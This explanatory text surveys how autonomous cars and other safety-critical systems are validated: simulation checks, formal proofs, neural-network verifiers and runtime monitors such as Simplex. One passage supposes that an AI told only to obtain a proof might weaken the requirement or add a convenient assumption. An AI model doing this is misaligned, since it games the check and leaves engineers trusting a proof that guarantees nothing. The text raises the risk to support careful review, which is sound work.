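Testers can measure how far a simulator differs from reality by comparing overall figures such as crash rates. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the group had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made errors until the mix of crash types matched real statistics. A stronger check would use crashes from a city not used in the adjustment.

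Another way to check a simulator is to repeat individual scenarios on a test track. Suppose the simulated car stops from 90 km/h in 44.6 metres and the real one needs 48. The simulator then underestimates the stopping distance by about 7%, and testers should doubt every pass with a smaller margin than that. Such errors matter especially in falsification, because the search concentrates on scenarios with the narrowest margins, where a small error can turn a crash into a pass or the reverse.

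Feng and colleagues combined the two settings by driving a real car running Autoware round two test tracks while its software responded to virtual vehicles. With importance sampling, they needed only 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to estimate the crash rate to within 30%; with ordinary traffic they would have needed more than 20 million on each. The car had real brakes and tyres, but the other drivers were still simulated. Liu and colleagues also ran a few track tests, including tests of two driving skills on a Tesla, which passed both, but only to show that the procedure was feasible. Warner and colleagues did not examine the gap between simulation and reality. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, warned that AI-generated scenarios can be unrealistic, and knew of no established method for deciding when a simulation is realistic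 enough.

A search can find only failures that its simulator can represent. The ACAS X simulator had perfect sensors and pilots who followed every instruction after a fixed delay, so no search could have revealed a near-collision caused by a faulty altitude reading. It also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are probably even rarer than its model implied. The truck tests varied errors in the position of one vehicle, so they could not show what happens when the truck fails to detect that vehicle. Ariane 5's simulated flights missed the fatal overflow because they used software stand-ins that could not reproduce it.

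### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues point out that a search that ends without a near-collision is ambiguous. Either none was possible from that starting position, or the program failed to find it. Only a proof could settle the matter, and researchers have attempted proofs for the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a version of the system for drones. Testers who have only a search should record enough for somebody else to judge how hard they looked. For emergency braking, the record should include:

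- the versions of the car's software and of the simulator;
- the requirement, the score and the narrowest escape, since a gap of 0.2 metres calls for more searching than one of 9 metres;
- everything the search varied, with the ranges and assumed probabilities, and everything it held fixed, such as a clean lens and new tyres;
- the scenarios that testers excluded as impossible to survive, and the rule they used;
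- the search method, its settings, the number of runs and the random seeds, so that others can repeat it;
- the largest difference that anyone has measured between the simulator and a real car;
- whether the same search found a fault that the testers had planted on purpose, such as a half-second delay in braking.

The planted fault is probably the most informative entry, because a search that misses a known fault gives little reason to believe there are no unknown ones.

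The zero-failure bound does not apply to a search of this kind, because its runs are not a random sample of real use. The truck's 2,000 ordinary runs were a random sample, at least of the errors that Warner and colleagues assumed. They support the claim that fewer than 0.15% of such runs end in a collision. All the collisions that the searches later found are compatible with that claim.

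## Proving that a system meets its requirements

Unlike a search, which can miss a collision, a proof can rule collisions out because it deals with whole groups of cases at once. Take the requirement that Python's abs never returns a negative number when given a whole number. If the input is zero or more, the function returns it unchanged, so the result is not negative. If the input is below zero, the function reverses its sign, so the result is positive. These two cases cover every whole number, so we can prove the requirement without running the function.

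The argument is correct for mathematical integers, but Math.abs returns a negative number for the lowest 32-bit value. A proof is always about a model, here a model of arithmetic, and it covers the real program only where the program behaves as the model does. If an engineer adds the 32-bit limit to the model, the second case of the proof fails at exactly that value.

### Model checking

A model checker is a program that checks whether a model of a system meets a requirement. The model describes the system's possible states and the steps between them. Engineers usually write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The checker works through every state the model can reach, then either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks it.

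A simple model of a Patriot battery might record four facts: whether the battery is ready or on standby, whether it is set to fire automatically, whether it has a missile track, and whether the operator has confirmed the target. That makes 16 states. Suppose the battery must never fire at an unconfirmed target. Starting from standby with automatic fire on, the checker would find that a track can appear, the operator can switch to ready, and the battery then fires without confirmation. This is essentially how a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

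State-space explosion limits model checking as well as testing. Engineers keep models small by leaving out details, which means assuming that those details don't matter.

### Theorem proving for software and motion

Nobody can list all the states of a moving car, because its position and speed vary continuously. Some theorem provers can handle such systems. They take a hybrid program, which alternates decisions by software with motion described by differential equations, along with a requirement and usually hints from an expert. They return a proof in which the computer has checked every step. If the attempt fails, the expert may get only a list of unproved steps and can't tell from it whether the requirement is false or the proof is just hard to find.

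Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, gives a small example. A particle starts at distance 1 from a central point and circles it. At each step the software picks any number u that is zero or negative, and the particle's coordinates x and y, measured from the centre, then change at the rates ux + y and −x + uy. The requirement is that the particle never gets further than 1 from the centre. This can be proved without calculating the particle's path. The squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate 2u(x² + y²), which cannot be positive, so the distance never grows, whatever the software picks and however long each step lasts.

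### A vehicle that always stops in time

The same kind of reasoning works for a vehicle driving towards a stationary obstacle. Every t seconds, its software compares its speed v with the clear distance d, then either accelerates at up to A or brakes at b. It may accelerate only if

d > vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle could travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. The proof tracks the margin d − v²/(2b), the clear distance minus the distance needed to stop from the current speed.

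1. The vehicle starts with a margin above zero. This is an assumption.
2. If it brakes for s seconds, it covers vs − bs²/2. Its stopping distance falls by exactly the same amount, so the margin does not change.
3. If it accelerates for s seconds, it covers at most vs + As²/2 and then needs at most (v + As)²/(2b) to stop. The total is largest at the end of the interval, when s = t, and the software has already checked that d is greater than that. The margin therefore stays above zero.

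So if the margin is above zero at one check, it is still above zero at the next, and therefore at every later one, which means the vehicle never reaches the obstacle. A statement that stays true through every step is called an invariant, and finding a suitable one is often the hard part of a proof. The three steps of this proof cover every speed, distance and sequence of decisions, on journeys of any length.

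With v = 20 m/s, t = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the vehicle needs about 36 metres (2 + 0.01 + 34). If it is 40 metres from the obstacle, it may accelerate for two intervals. It is then 35.96 metres away, travelling at 20.4 m/s, and has to brake. If it keeps braking, it stops about 1.3 metres short of the obstacle.

On a wet road the brakes may achieve only 3 m/s², and the distance required rises to about 70 metres. Software that still assumes 6 m/s² would let the vehicle accelerate when it is 40 metres from the obstacle, and it would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The proof still holds, because it shows only that the vehicle stops in time if its brakes achieve b. That assumption is false here, much as an assumption that was true of Ariane 4 was false for Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers could always assume 3 m/s², which would make the vehicle overly cautious on dry roads,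 or they could have the vehicle check its grip as it drives. The proof also assumes that the vehicle measures d and v exactly, that every check happens on time and that the obstacle doesn't move.

Real controllers are more complicated. Ishii used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to study the part of the driving program Autoware that follows a planned path. A detailed model needed trigonometric functions, which made its properties hard to prove, so Ishii adapted a simpler one in which the controller may use any curve and acceleration within certain limits. The result therefore applies to any software that keeps within those limits. Ishii proved that a vehicle modelled this way stays close to its planned path and speed, then used simulated drives to check how well Autoware fitted the model. Autoware reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

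The link between the proof and the actual code therefore depends on testing. The proof also doesn't cover whether the planned path is sensible, and a car that follows its path accurately will still crash if the path leads into another car.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis takes a set of starting states, the system's equations of motion and limits on anything uncertain. It computes a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach within a given time. If that region contains no dangerous states, the system is safe for that time.

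Suppose a car begins braking 50 metres from a wall. Its speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, and its brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s every second. The longest distance it could need to stop is 21²/10, or 44.1 metres. Complicated systems have no such formula, so a program advances in small steps and assumes the worst case for every uncertainty. If it treats the car as holding its top speed for each whole second, it gets 21 + 16 + 11 + 6 + 1 = 55 metres, which is beyond the wall. With half-second steps it gets 49.5 metres, which proves that the car stops in time.

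The first answer showed a collision only because of the rounding. So when the region touches something dangerous, the engineer has to repeat the analysis with smaller steps or look for an actual failure. Smaller steps take more computing, and the regions get harder to calculate as the number of changing quantities rises.

### What robot researchers use

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Model checking appeared in 130 of them and theorem proving in 18, while 31 combined several formal methods. To describe the robot, 117 papers used states and transitions and only 12 used differential equations. This suggests that researchers have proved much more about robots' decisions than about their motion.

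The survey's search terms included model checking and theorem proving, and Azaiez and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the share of these methods compared with those not named. Their count has no separate category for reachability analysis. Only a minority of the papers, 31 in total, applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component. There were no more than six such papers in any year, although the number has been rising since 2018.

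### Proving rules for traffic

The stopping condition above is a special case of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the mathematical model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed as an alternative to counting miles. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on having right of way.
- Take care where the view is limited.
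- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the obstacle is a moving car that may brake. The safe gap is the distance from the earlier formula minus v<sub>f</sub>²/(2B), where v<sub>f</sub> is the front car's speed and B is the hardest it is expected to brake. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and B is 8 m/s², the front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 36 − 25 = 11 metres. A car whose gap is too small must, after a short response time, brake until the gap is safe again. A moment-to-moment argument like the one for the stationary obstacle shows that it never hits the car in front.

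RSS treats other vehicles one at a time. Each vehicle limits how much the car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all of them. Ten neighbours therefore require ten calculations, not one for every combination of their movements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their rules to make this possible. If they had also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the rules could have demanded acceleration and braking at once.

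A car that obeys RSS should never cause a crash, but it can still be in one. For example, a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. If everybody obeyed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

The front car may brake harder than expected, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. If it brakes at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 16 metres, and a car following at 11 metres will hit it. Raising B makes the assumption safer but the driving more cautious. In the extreme, the car would leave 36 metres, as if every vehicle ahead were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads if necessary. Choosing them is a question of validation, because mathematics cannot determine how much risk a "reasonable" driver should accept.

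Sensing is a more serious problem, because the proof assumes that the car knows the gap and both speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors statistically, by requiring at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate these subsystems. The arithmetic is plausible. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together in about one hour out of a billion. Confirming the rate for each subsystem takes about 95,000 hours by the zero-failure bound. But Butler and Finelli's objection to multiple software versions applies here too, since no test of this size can establish that the failures are independent. Heavy rain, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

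RSS is therefore most convincing as a check on a car's decisions. It prevents crashes caused by poor decisions based on correct information, but engineers need other evidence that the information is correct.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

A neural network consists of thousands or millions of learned numbers, with no written rules to reason about. The best-studied attempt to prove something about one concerns ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had a table of the best manoeuvre for each situation, but at more than two gigabytes it was large for certified aircraft computers. They trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds, and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

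Testers had earlier run ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot show that a network with continuous inputs never gives a wrong answer. Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which ReLUs are passing numbers on, the network is a set of linear equations that standard methods can solve. But 300 ReLUs allow 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, a number with 91 digits.

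A proof can cover every input without testing each one, as a network with two ReLUs illustrates. The input x lies between −1 and 1. One ReLU receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The requirement is that this sum never exceeds 1. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so a rough bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose to prove the requirement. Splitting the inputs into two cases gives exact values. If x is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs zero and the sum is x. If x is negative, the first outputs zero and the sum is −x. Neither can exceed 1, so checking these two cases proves the requirement for infinitely many inputs.

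Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the requirement. It lets some ReLUs temporarily have impossible values, corrects them one by one, and splits on a ReLU only after repeated corrections have failed. Meanwhile it narrows the range of every value, which often shows that a ReLU can only be on or only off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

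They checked ten requirements, some on many of the networks and some on only one. Among the results:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no alert" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "no alert" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With the other aircraft directly ahead, the network always gives an alert (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
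| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Ran out of time on the one network tried |
| With a large vertical separation, after advising a weak left turn, the network either repeats it or gives no alert | False for the one network tried |

The proofs for the first requirement took about 110 hours of computing. The failure in the last row was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexamples helped engineers see that this requirement was wrong.

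### Proofs that rounding can break

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers only approximately. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add up the millions of numbers in a neural network in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different answers on different machines. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic and could not fully guarantee its results.

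Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's proof wrong for the network as it actually runs. They took networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs and adjusted an image's brightness until a verifier could only just prove that no slight change would alter the label. They then searched for tiny changes within the permitted range and found some that made the running network give a different label, despite the proof.

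In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behaved quite differently on a particular machine than in the verifiers' mathematics. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the verifier would still analyse an ideal network rather than the one that runs.

If a network was trained in good faith, rounding matters mainly when a requirement barely holds, so engineers can gain some protection by proving the requirement with a margin. This margin does not protect them against a dishonest supplier. Jia and Rinard argue that ad hoc adjustments cannot restore the guarantee and that verifiers must model the arithmetic of the deployed system. Engineers can also run the network in whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding is absent or has a known limit.

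### What current verifiers can handle

Neural-network verifiers have improved considerably since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between them. The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy problem. With less than two minutes allowed for each, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and requirement, proving the requirement in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Like most of the leading tools, it quickly calculates rough bounds on a graphics processor and splits a problem only when the bounds are too rough to decide it.

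Size alone no longer defeats the best tools. The winner solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million learned numbers. Other networks are hard despite being small:

| Problems | Best tool's result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified object detector | 66 of 72 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | 38 of 60 |
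| Small vision transformers | 200 of 200 for one tool, 123 for the next |

The last result needs caution because a false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The people who set these problems had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples. ACT, the tool with the perfect score, gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers. The organisers deducted 150 points for each wrong answer and awarded 10 for each correct one. They also now require a counterexample to satisfy the problem's conditions exactly. In earlier years it could count even if it met them only approximately, so one tool could prove a requirement and another could refute it, and both could be right. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can still decide the closest cases.

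These problems are much narrower than what a driverless car needs. Most of those involving images test robustness, meaning whether any small change to one particular picture can change the network's answer. A proof covers only that picture and slightly altered versions of it, and the network may give the same wrong answer for all of them. The object detector takes pictures of just 52 by 52 pixels. One classifier, trained to be easy to verify, sorts tiny photographs into ten categories. It got 84% right, but the winning tool could prove only 66% both correct and robust, even when each pixel could change by no more than 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. None of these proofs establishes whether a car will recognise pedestrians, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

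### Proofs and verifiers written by AI

An AI wrote Vibecheck, the verifier that came second. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong. Bak's earlier verifier, nnenum, came eleventh, with 58 wrong or unsupported answers. AI has made it easier to build a good verifier, at least for people who know the field as well as Bak does.

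That does not measure how much AI has reduced the work of proving properties of ordinary software, such as a flight program. There is good reason to expect a reduction, because an AI can try thousands of invariants and a theorem prover checks each step mechanically, so a bad invariant wastes only computing time. The proof is equally valid whether a person or a machine thought of it. Neural-network verifiers do not yet offer the same safeguard. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists usually has to be taken on trust. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce checkable proofs, which would matter even more if AI writes the tools.

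A mechanical check cannot show that the requirement was worth proving. A vehicle that never moves satisfies the rule that it must never hit anything, so Ishii also proved that the vehicle can reach its target. If the assumptions contradict one another, any statement follows from them and the prover will accept it. This would happen if one file set the braking deceleration to at least 6 m/s² and another set it to at most 5 m/s². An AI told only to obtain a proof might weaken the requirement or add a convenient assumption, so somebody has to read both the requirement and the assumptions.

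Writing good requirements is difficult even for experts. Leahy and colleagues note that people are expected to act reasonably, and that what counts as reasonable is usually obvious to other people but very hard to state precisely. Their example target is less than one accident per million hours on major roads in daylight. Before engineers can prove that a system meets it, they have to turn it into separate requirements for the sensors, brakes and software, then show that these together achieve the target. Each part needs its own kind of description, such as pixels, decisions or forces on a wheel, and Leahy and colleagues consider reasoning across them an open research problem.

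Engineers also have to build the model of the world, and as Leahy and colleagues point out, they cannot model an aspect of the surroundings that nobody knows about. An engineer can include wet roads in the stopping proof by giving b a lower value, but only after somebody has thought of wet roads and measured how well the vehicle brakes on them.

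## Monitoring a system while it runs

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a working system and raises an alarm or acts when a stated condition is broken. It requires less foresight than a proof. For example, if a proof relies on the assumption that the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 6 m/s every second, the monitor measures the actual deceleration and raises an alarm when it falls below that rate. The monitor doesn't need to distinguish between a wet road, worn tyres, spilt oil or a cause that nobody listed, because all of them affect the same measurement.

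Engineers still have to verify the monitor and the system's response to an alarm, but this is usually much less work than verifying everything else. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using monitoring alongside testing and proof, since neither can guarantee that a system with learned components will behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

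### Rules and stopwatches

Runtime verification checks one actual run of a system against a formal rule. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) compares it to testing because both deal with concrete runs, but a monitor does not choose the inputs. A monitor follows only the states the system enters, so state-space explosion is hardly a problem.

One rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, requires a car that is following too closely to start braking within a short response time, such as half a second. Several times a second, the monitor calculates the safe gap from the speeds of the two cars. If the actual gap is smaller, the monitor starts a timer, which it resets once the car brakes hard enough or the gap is safe again. If the timer reaches half a second, the monitor raises an alarm, whether the planning software made a bad decision or crashed.

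A monitor can report a broken rule only after the system breaks it, so engineers choose rules that a system would break well before anyone gets hurt. They also have to add deadlines to some rules. For example, no monitor can establish that a car has broken the rule "eventually reach the destination", because the car might still arrive later.

### Checking a proof's assumptions

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, a method for deriving monitors from a safety proof. Engineers first prove that a model of the system is safe. ModelPlex then derives the measurements that would show whether the real system is behaving as the model allows, along with a proof that these measurements are sufficient. Most of the reasoning is done before release, and the rest relies on measurements taken while the system runs.

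For the vehicle in the stopping-distance proof, the checks after each interval would be roughly these:

- If the software chose to accelerate, the clear distance really was above the minimum in the formula.
- The vehicle has gained no more speed and covered no more ground than the model allows.
- If the vehicle braked, it has lost at least as much speed as the model requires.

Suppose the vehicle begins braking at 20.4 m/s on a wet road, where it decelerates at 3 m/s² instead of 6. After a tenth of a second it should have slowed to 19.8 m/s, but it is travelling at 20.1 m/s, so the last check fails.

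Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball. The proof shows that the ball never rises above the height it was dropped from, and to keep the mathematics simple it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Every real ball loses some, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first bounce. The ball will not rise too high, because losing speed makes it bounce lower. The alarm shows only that the proof no longer applies. To avoid this alarm, engineers would have to prove a more general theorem that also covers balls that lose speed.

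Real sensors and computers complicate these checks. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can observe only part of their own state. Another tool, VeriPhy, converts the checks from exact arithmetic into machine code and proves each step of the conversion correct. Rounding should therefore not undermine the checks, although it can undermine proofs about neural networks.

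Ishii applied the same approach by hand to Autoware's path-following software. To check whether the software stayed within the assumptions of the proof for a simplified vehicle, Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using two simulators. Each recorded drive was a series of overlapping segments, and each segment ended when the car reached or missed a target point. In the results below, a target counts as reached if the car came within 0.2 metres of it and within 0.8 m/s of the intended speed.

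| Outcome | Simpler simulator | More detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met, so the proof did not apply | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| No alarm, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| No alarm, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Alarm, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Alarm, target reached anyway | 1.1% | 1.2% |

In Ishii's experiments, the monitor never missed a failure in the segments where the proof applied, at this or any other setting. The proof does not guarantee this, because it shows only that the vehicle can reach its target, not that it will. With these tolerances, 84% of alarms were correct in the simpler simulator and 90% in the other. When Ishii relaxed the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s, the vehicle missed fewer targets but often still broke the proof's assumptions, and most alarms were false.

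The monitor in this study is far from ready to protect a real car. Ishii checked the recordings after each simulated drive, although the checks take little enough computation to run during one. Seven tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other produced no recordings because planning or control failed, so the percentages leave out some of the worst drives.

### Leaving the operational design domain

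A domain monitor compares current conditions with the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD allows up to 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, a rain gauge and a threshold are enough. For the Patriot system at Dhahran, a clock would have been enough, with a warning once the computer had run for longer than its specialists considered safe. But this only works if someone has included the condition in the ODD and given the system a way to measure it. The system also has to respond to what it detects. In one case that led to a recall, driverless cars detected water on a flooded road but drove on.

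Separate thresholds for each condition can miss dangerous combinations, such as moderate rain at dusk. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for self-parking cars. It feeds measurements of rain, fog, light and speed into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how conditions affect one another's probabilities. The network calculates how reliable the car's object detector is in the current conditions. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which engineers can later update from data.

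The two researchers also had a program learn more precise ODD boundaries from simulated drives. In some conditions, one learned rule apparently puts the car inside its domain only when the vehicle lighting is at most 60.48 lux. There may be a reason, such as glare, but the rule could also be an accident of the data, so an engineer should review such rules before a monitor enforces them.

A system usually stops when it leaves its domain. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues presented a more flexible response in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (April 2026), using an autonomous ship as the example. They divide the ship's surroundings into situations according to how many vessels of two types are nearby and how soon a collision could happen. They use test data to get the probability of moving from each situation to every other, or to a failure. A model checker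 then calculates the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations.

At sea, the program updates these probabilities from what the ship encounters. If the risk exceeds a limit, the program finds the most dangerous situation and forbids the ship to continue from there, which in practice means an emergency stop. It then recalculates the risk and repeats the process until the risk is acceptable or it has excluded four situations. The group tested the method on 20 variants in which random changes to the probabilities pushed the risk over a limit. With a fixed controller, the ship broke a requirement in all 20 variants, while the program found an acceptable controller in 14 of them.

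The limits were very loose. The ship met its requirements if the probability of a near-collision within 50 situations was below 95%, which allows a risk of almost 6% in each one. Part of the improvement also comes from the model's assumption that nothing can go wrong after an emergency stop, although another vessel can hit a stationary ship. The program learns about a new danger by observing its consequences, so it may learn too slowly when the danger is rare. The group calls its results preliminary. They show that the calculation can work during a voyage, at least in a simplified model, but provide little evidence about safety at sea.

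### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

An input can be within every limit in the ODD and still be unlike anything in a neural network's training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to recognise such inputs without anyone listing what might be unfamiliar. One method is to train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ. Another, which Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use, is to run a single network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off. In both, widely differing answers suggest that the training data did not determine the answer for that input.

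Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Some also classify static as an animal with high confidence. Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. For example, a bus with a new advertisement on its side may differ more from a network's training data than a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that one input in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of the dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million inputs:

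| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 99,999 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 1,050. If the detector checks ten camera images a second, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag only about one in 105,000 harmless inputs.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system acts. If the errors in successive images were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur only once in a million sequences, and the detector would still catch 86% of the dangerous ones. About nine alarms in ten would be correct. But successive images are nearly identical, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause it in the next. If every error persisted for three images, waiting for three alarms would not improve accuracy.

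How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to it. A car that slows slightly every ten seconds would annoy its passengers, but one that brakes hard is dangerous. In 2024 the driverless taxi company Cruise recalled its software because of unexpected braking. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the risk as being hit from behind by a vehicle following closely. Designers can therefore reserve drastic responses for the most reliable alarms and respond to doubtful ones with mild precautions, such as leaving a larger gap.

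### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is the standard design for acting on an alarm. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to Jackson, Richmond and colleagues in *Certified Control* (2021), a second controller based on the simpler control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

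The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 6 m/s², and the vehicle is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 m/s. It needs 33 metres to stop. At 30 metres it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore distinguish the safe states, in which nothing bad has happened, from the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can always recover, and the monitor switches at the edge of this smaller set.

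Delays shrink that set further. In the stopping-distance proof, a tenth of a second between checks, during which the vehicle might accelerate, raised the distance to 36 metres. If the monitor waits another half-second to confirm each alarm, the distance rises to 50 metres. Waiting may reduce false alarms, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier on every approach.

On the wet road, the alarm is correct but comes too late to be of much use. The monitor detects the weak braking within a tenth of a second, but by then the vehicle is 34 metres from the obstacle and needs 67 metres to stop. For the alarm to help, the vehicle would have to measure its grip earlier, perhaps by braking gently while the road ahead is clear.

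In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) state the requirements for guaranteeing that the system remains safe at every step. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action. There must be a set of states from which the simple controller can always take a safe action that keeps the system in the set, and the system must start in that set. These requirements must all hold in the conditions that the system actually meets. The guarantee then follows by the same kind of reasoning as in the stopping-distance proof.

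The proof does not depend on the complex controller, so developers can replace that controller with a neural network or update it every week without repeating the proof, provided that the simple controller and the monitor stay the same. For a product that changes often, this may be the greatest advantage of the design.

A monitor that cannot tell wet roads from dry ones has to assume the weakest braking, so it is more cautious than necessary on dry roads. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this caution by calculating the recoverable states for the current conditions while the system runs, and by choosing among several simple controllers. In their tests on path-following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults and when the complex controller had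 learned by imitation. The calculation depends on the robot's information about its conditions, though, so a mistake about the road surface could bring back the original danger.

### Hazards that a monitor cannot detect

Simplex protects against bad decisions, but in its standard form both controllers rely on the same interpretation of the sensor data. If the software that interprets the sensors misses a pedestrian, neither controller will brake for that person. Jackson and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the design for driverless cars, where interpreting sensor data is harder than steering and braking.

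Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own way of detecting obstacles cannot have all three of the qualities it needs: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. Their example is a laser scanner in falling snow. A simple monitor that brakes when 10% of the laser points are too close would stop for snowflakes on an empty road, while one that waits for 90% would miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles is difficult to verify.

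In their solution, the main software does the difficult work and the monitor checks the result. The main software removes the points it attributes to snow and submits the rest as evidence that the road is clear. Each remaining point shows that nothing blocked the laser up to that distance. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that no gap between them is too wide. If the software wrongly removes a fallen branch as snow, it leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the evidence.

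The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 in the software it checked, and the group proved it correct by hand. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. It worked, but it checks only for obstacles above a certain width and height. It can miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the points, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock.

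Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose monitor has its own laser-based detector with a proven range. The detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the scanner and its settings. If k is 0.01 and c is 0.2 metres, for example, the detector is certain to find an object half a metre tall from 30 metres away. A vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² without delay can stop within that distance from about 68 km/h. The detector is certain to find a person lying down, 25 centimetres high, only from within 5 metres, which is enough room for the same vehicle to stop from about 28 km/h.

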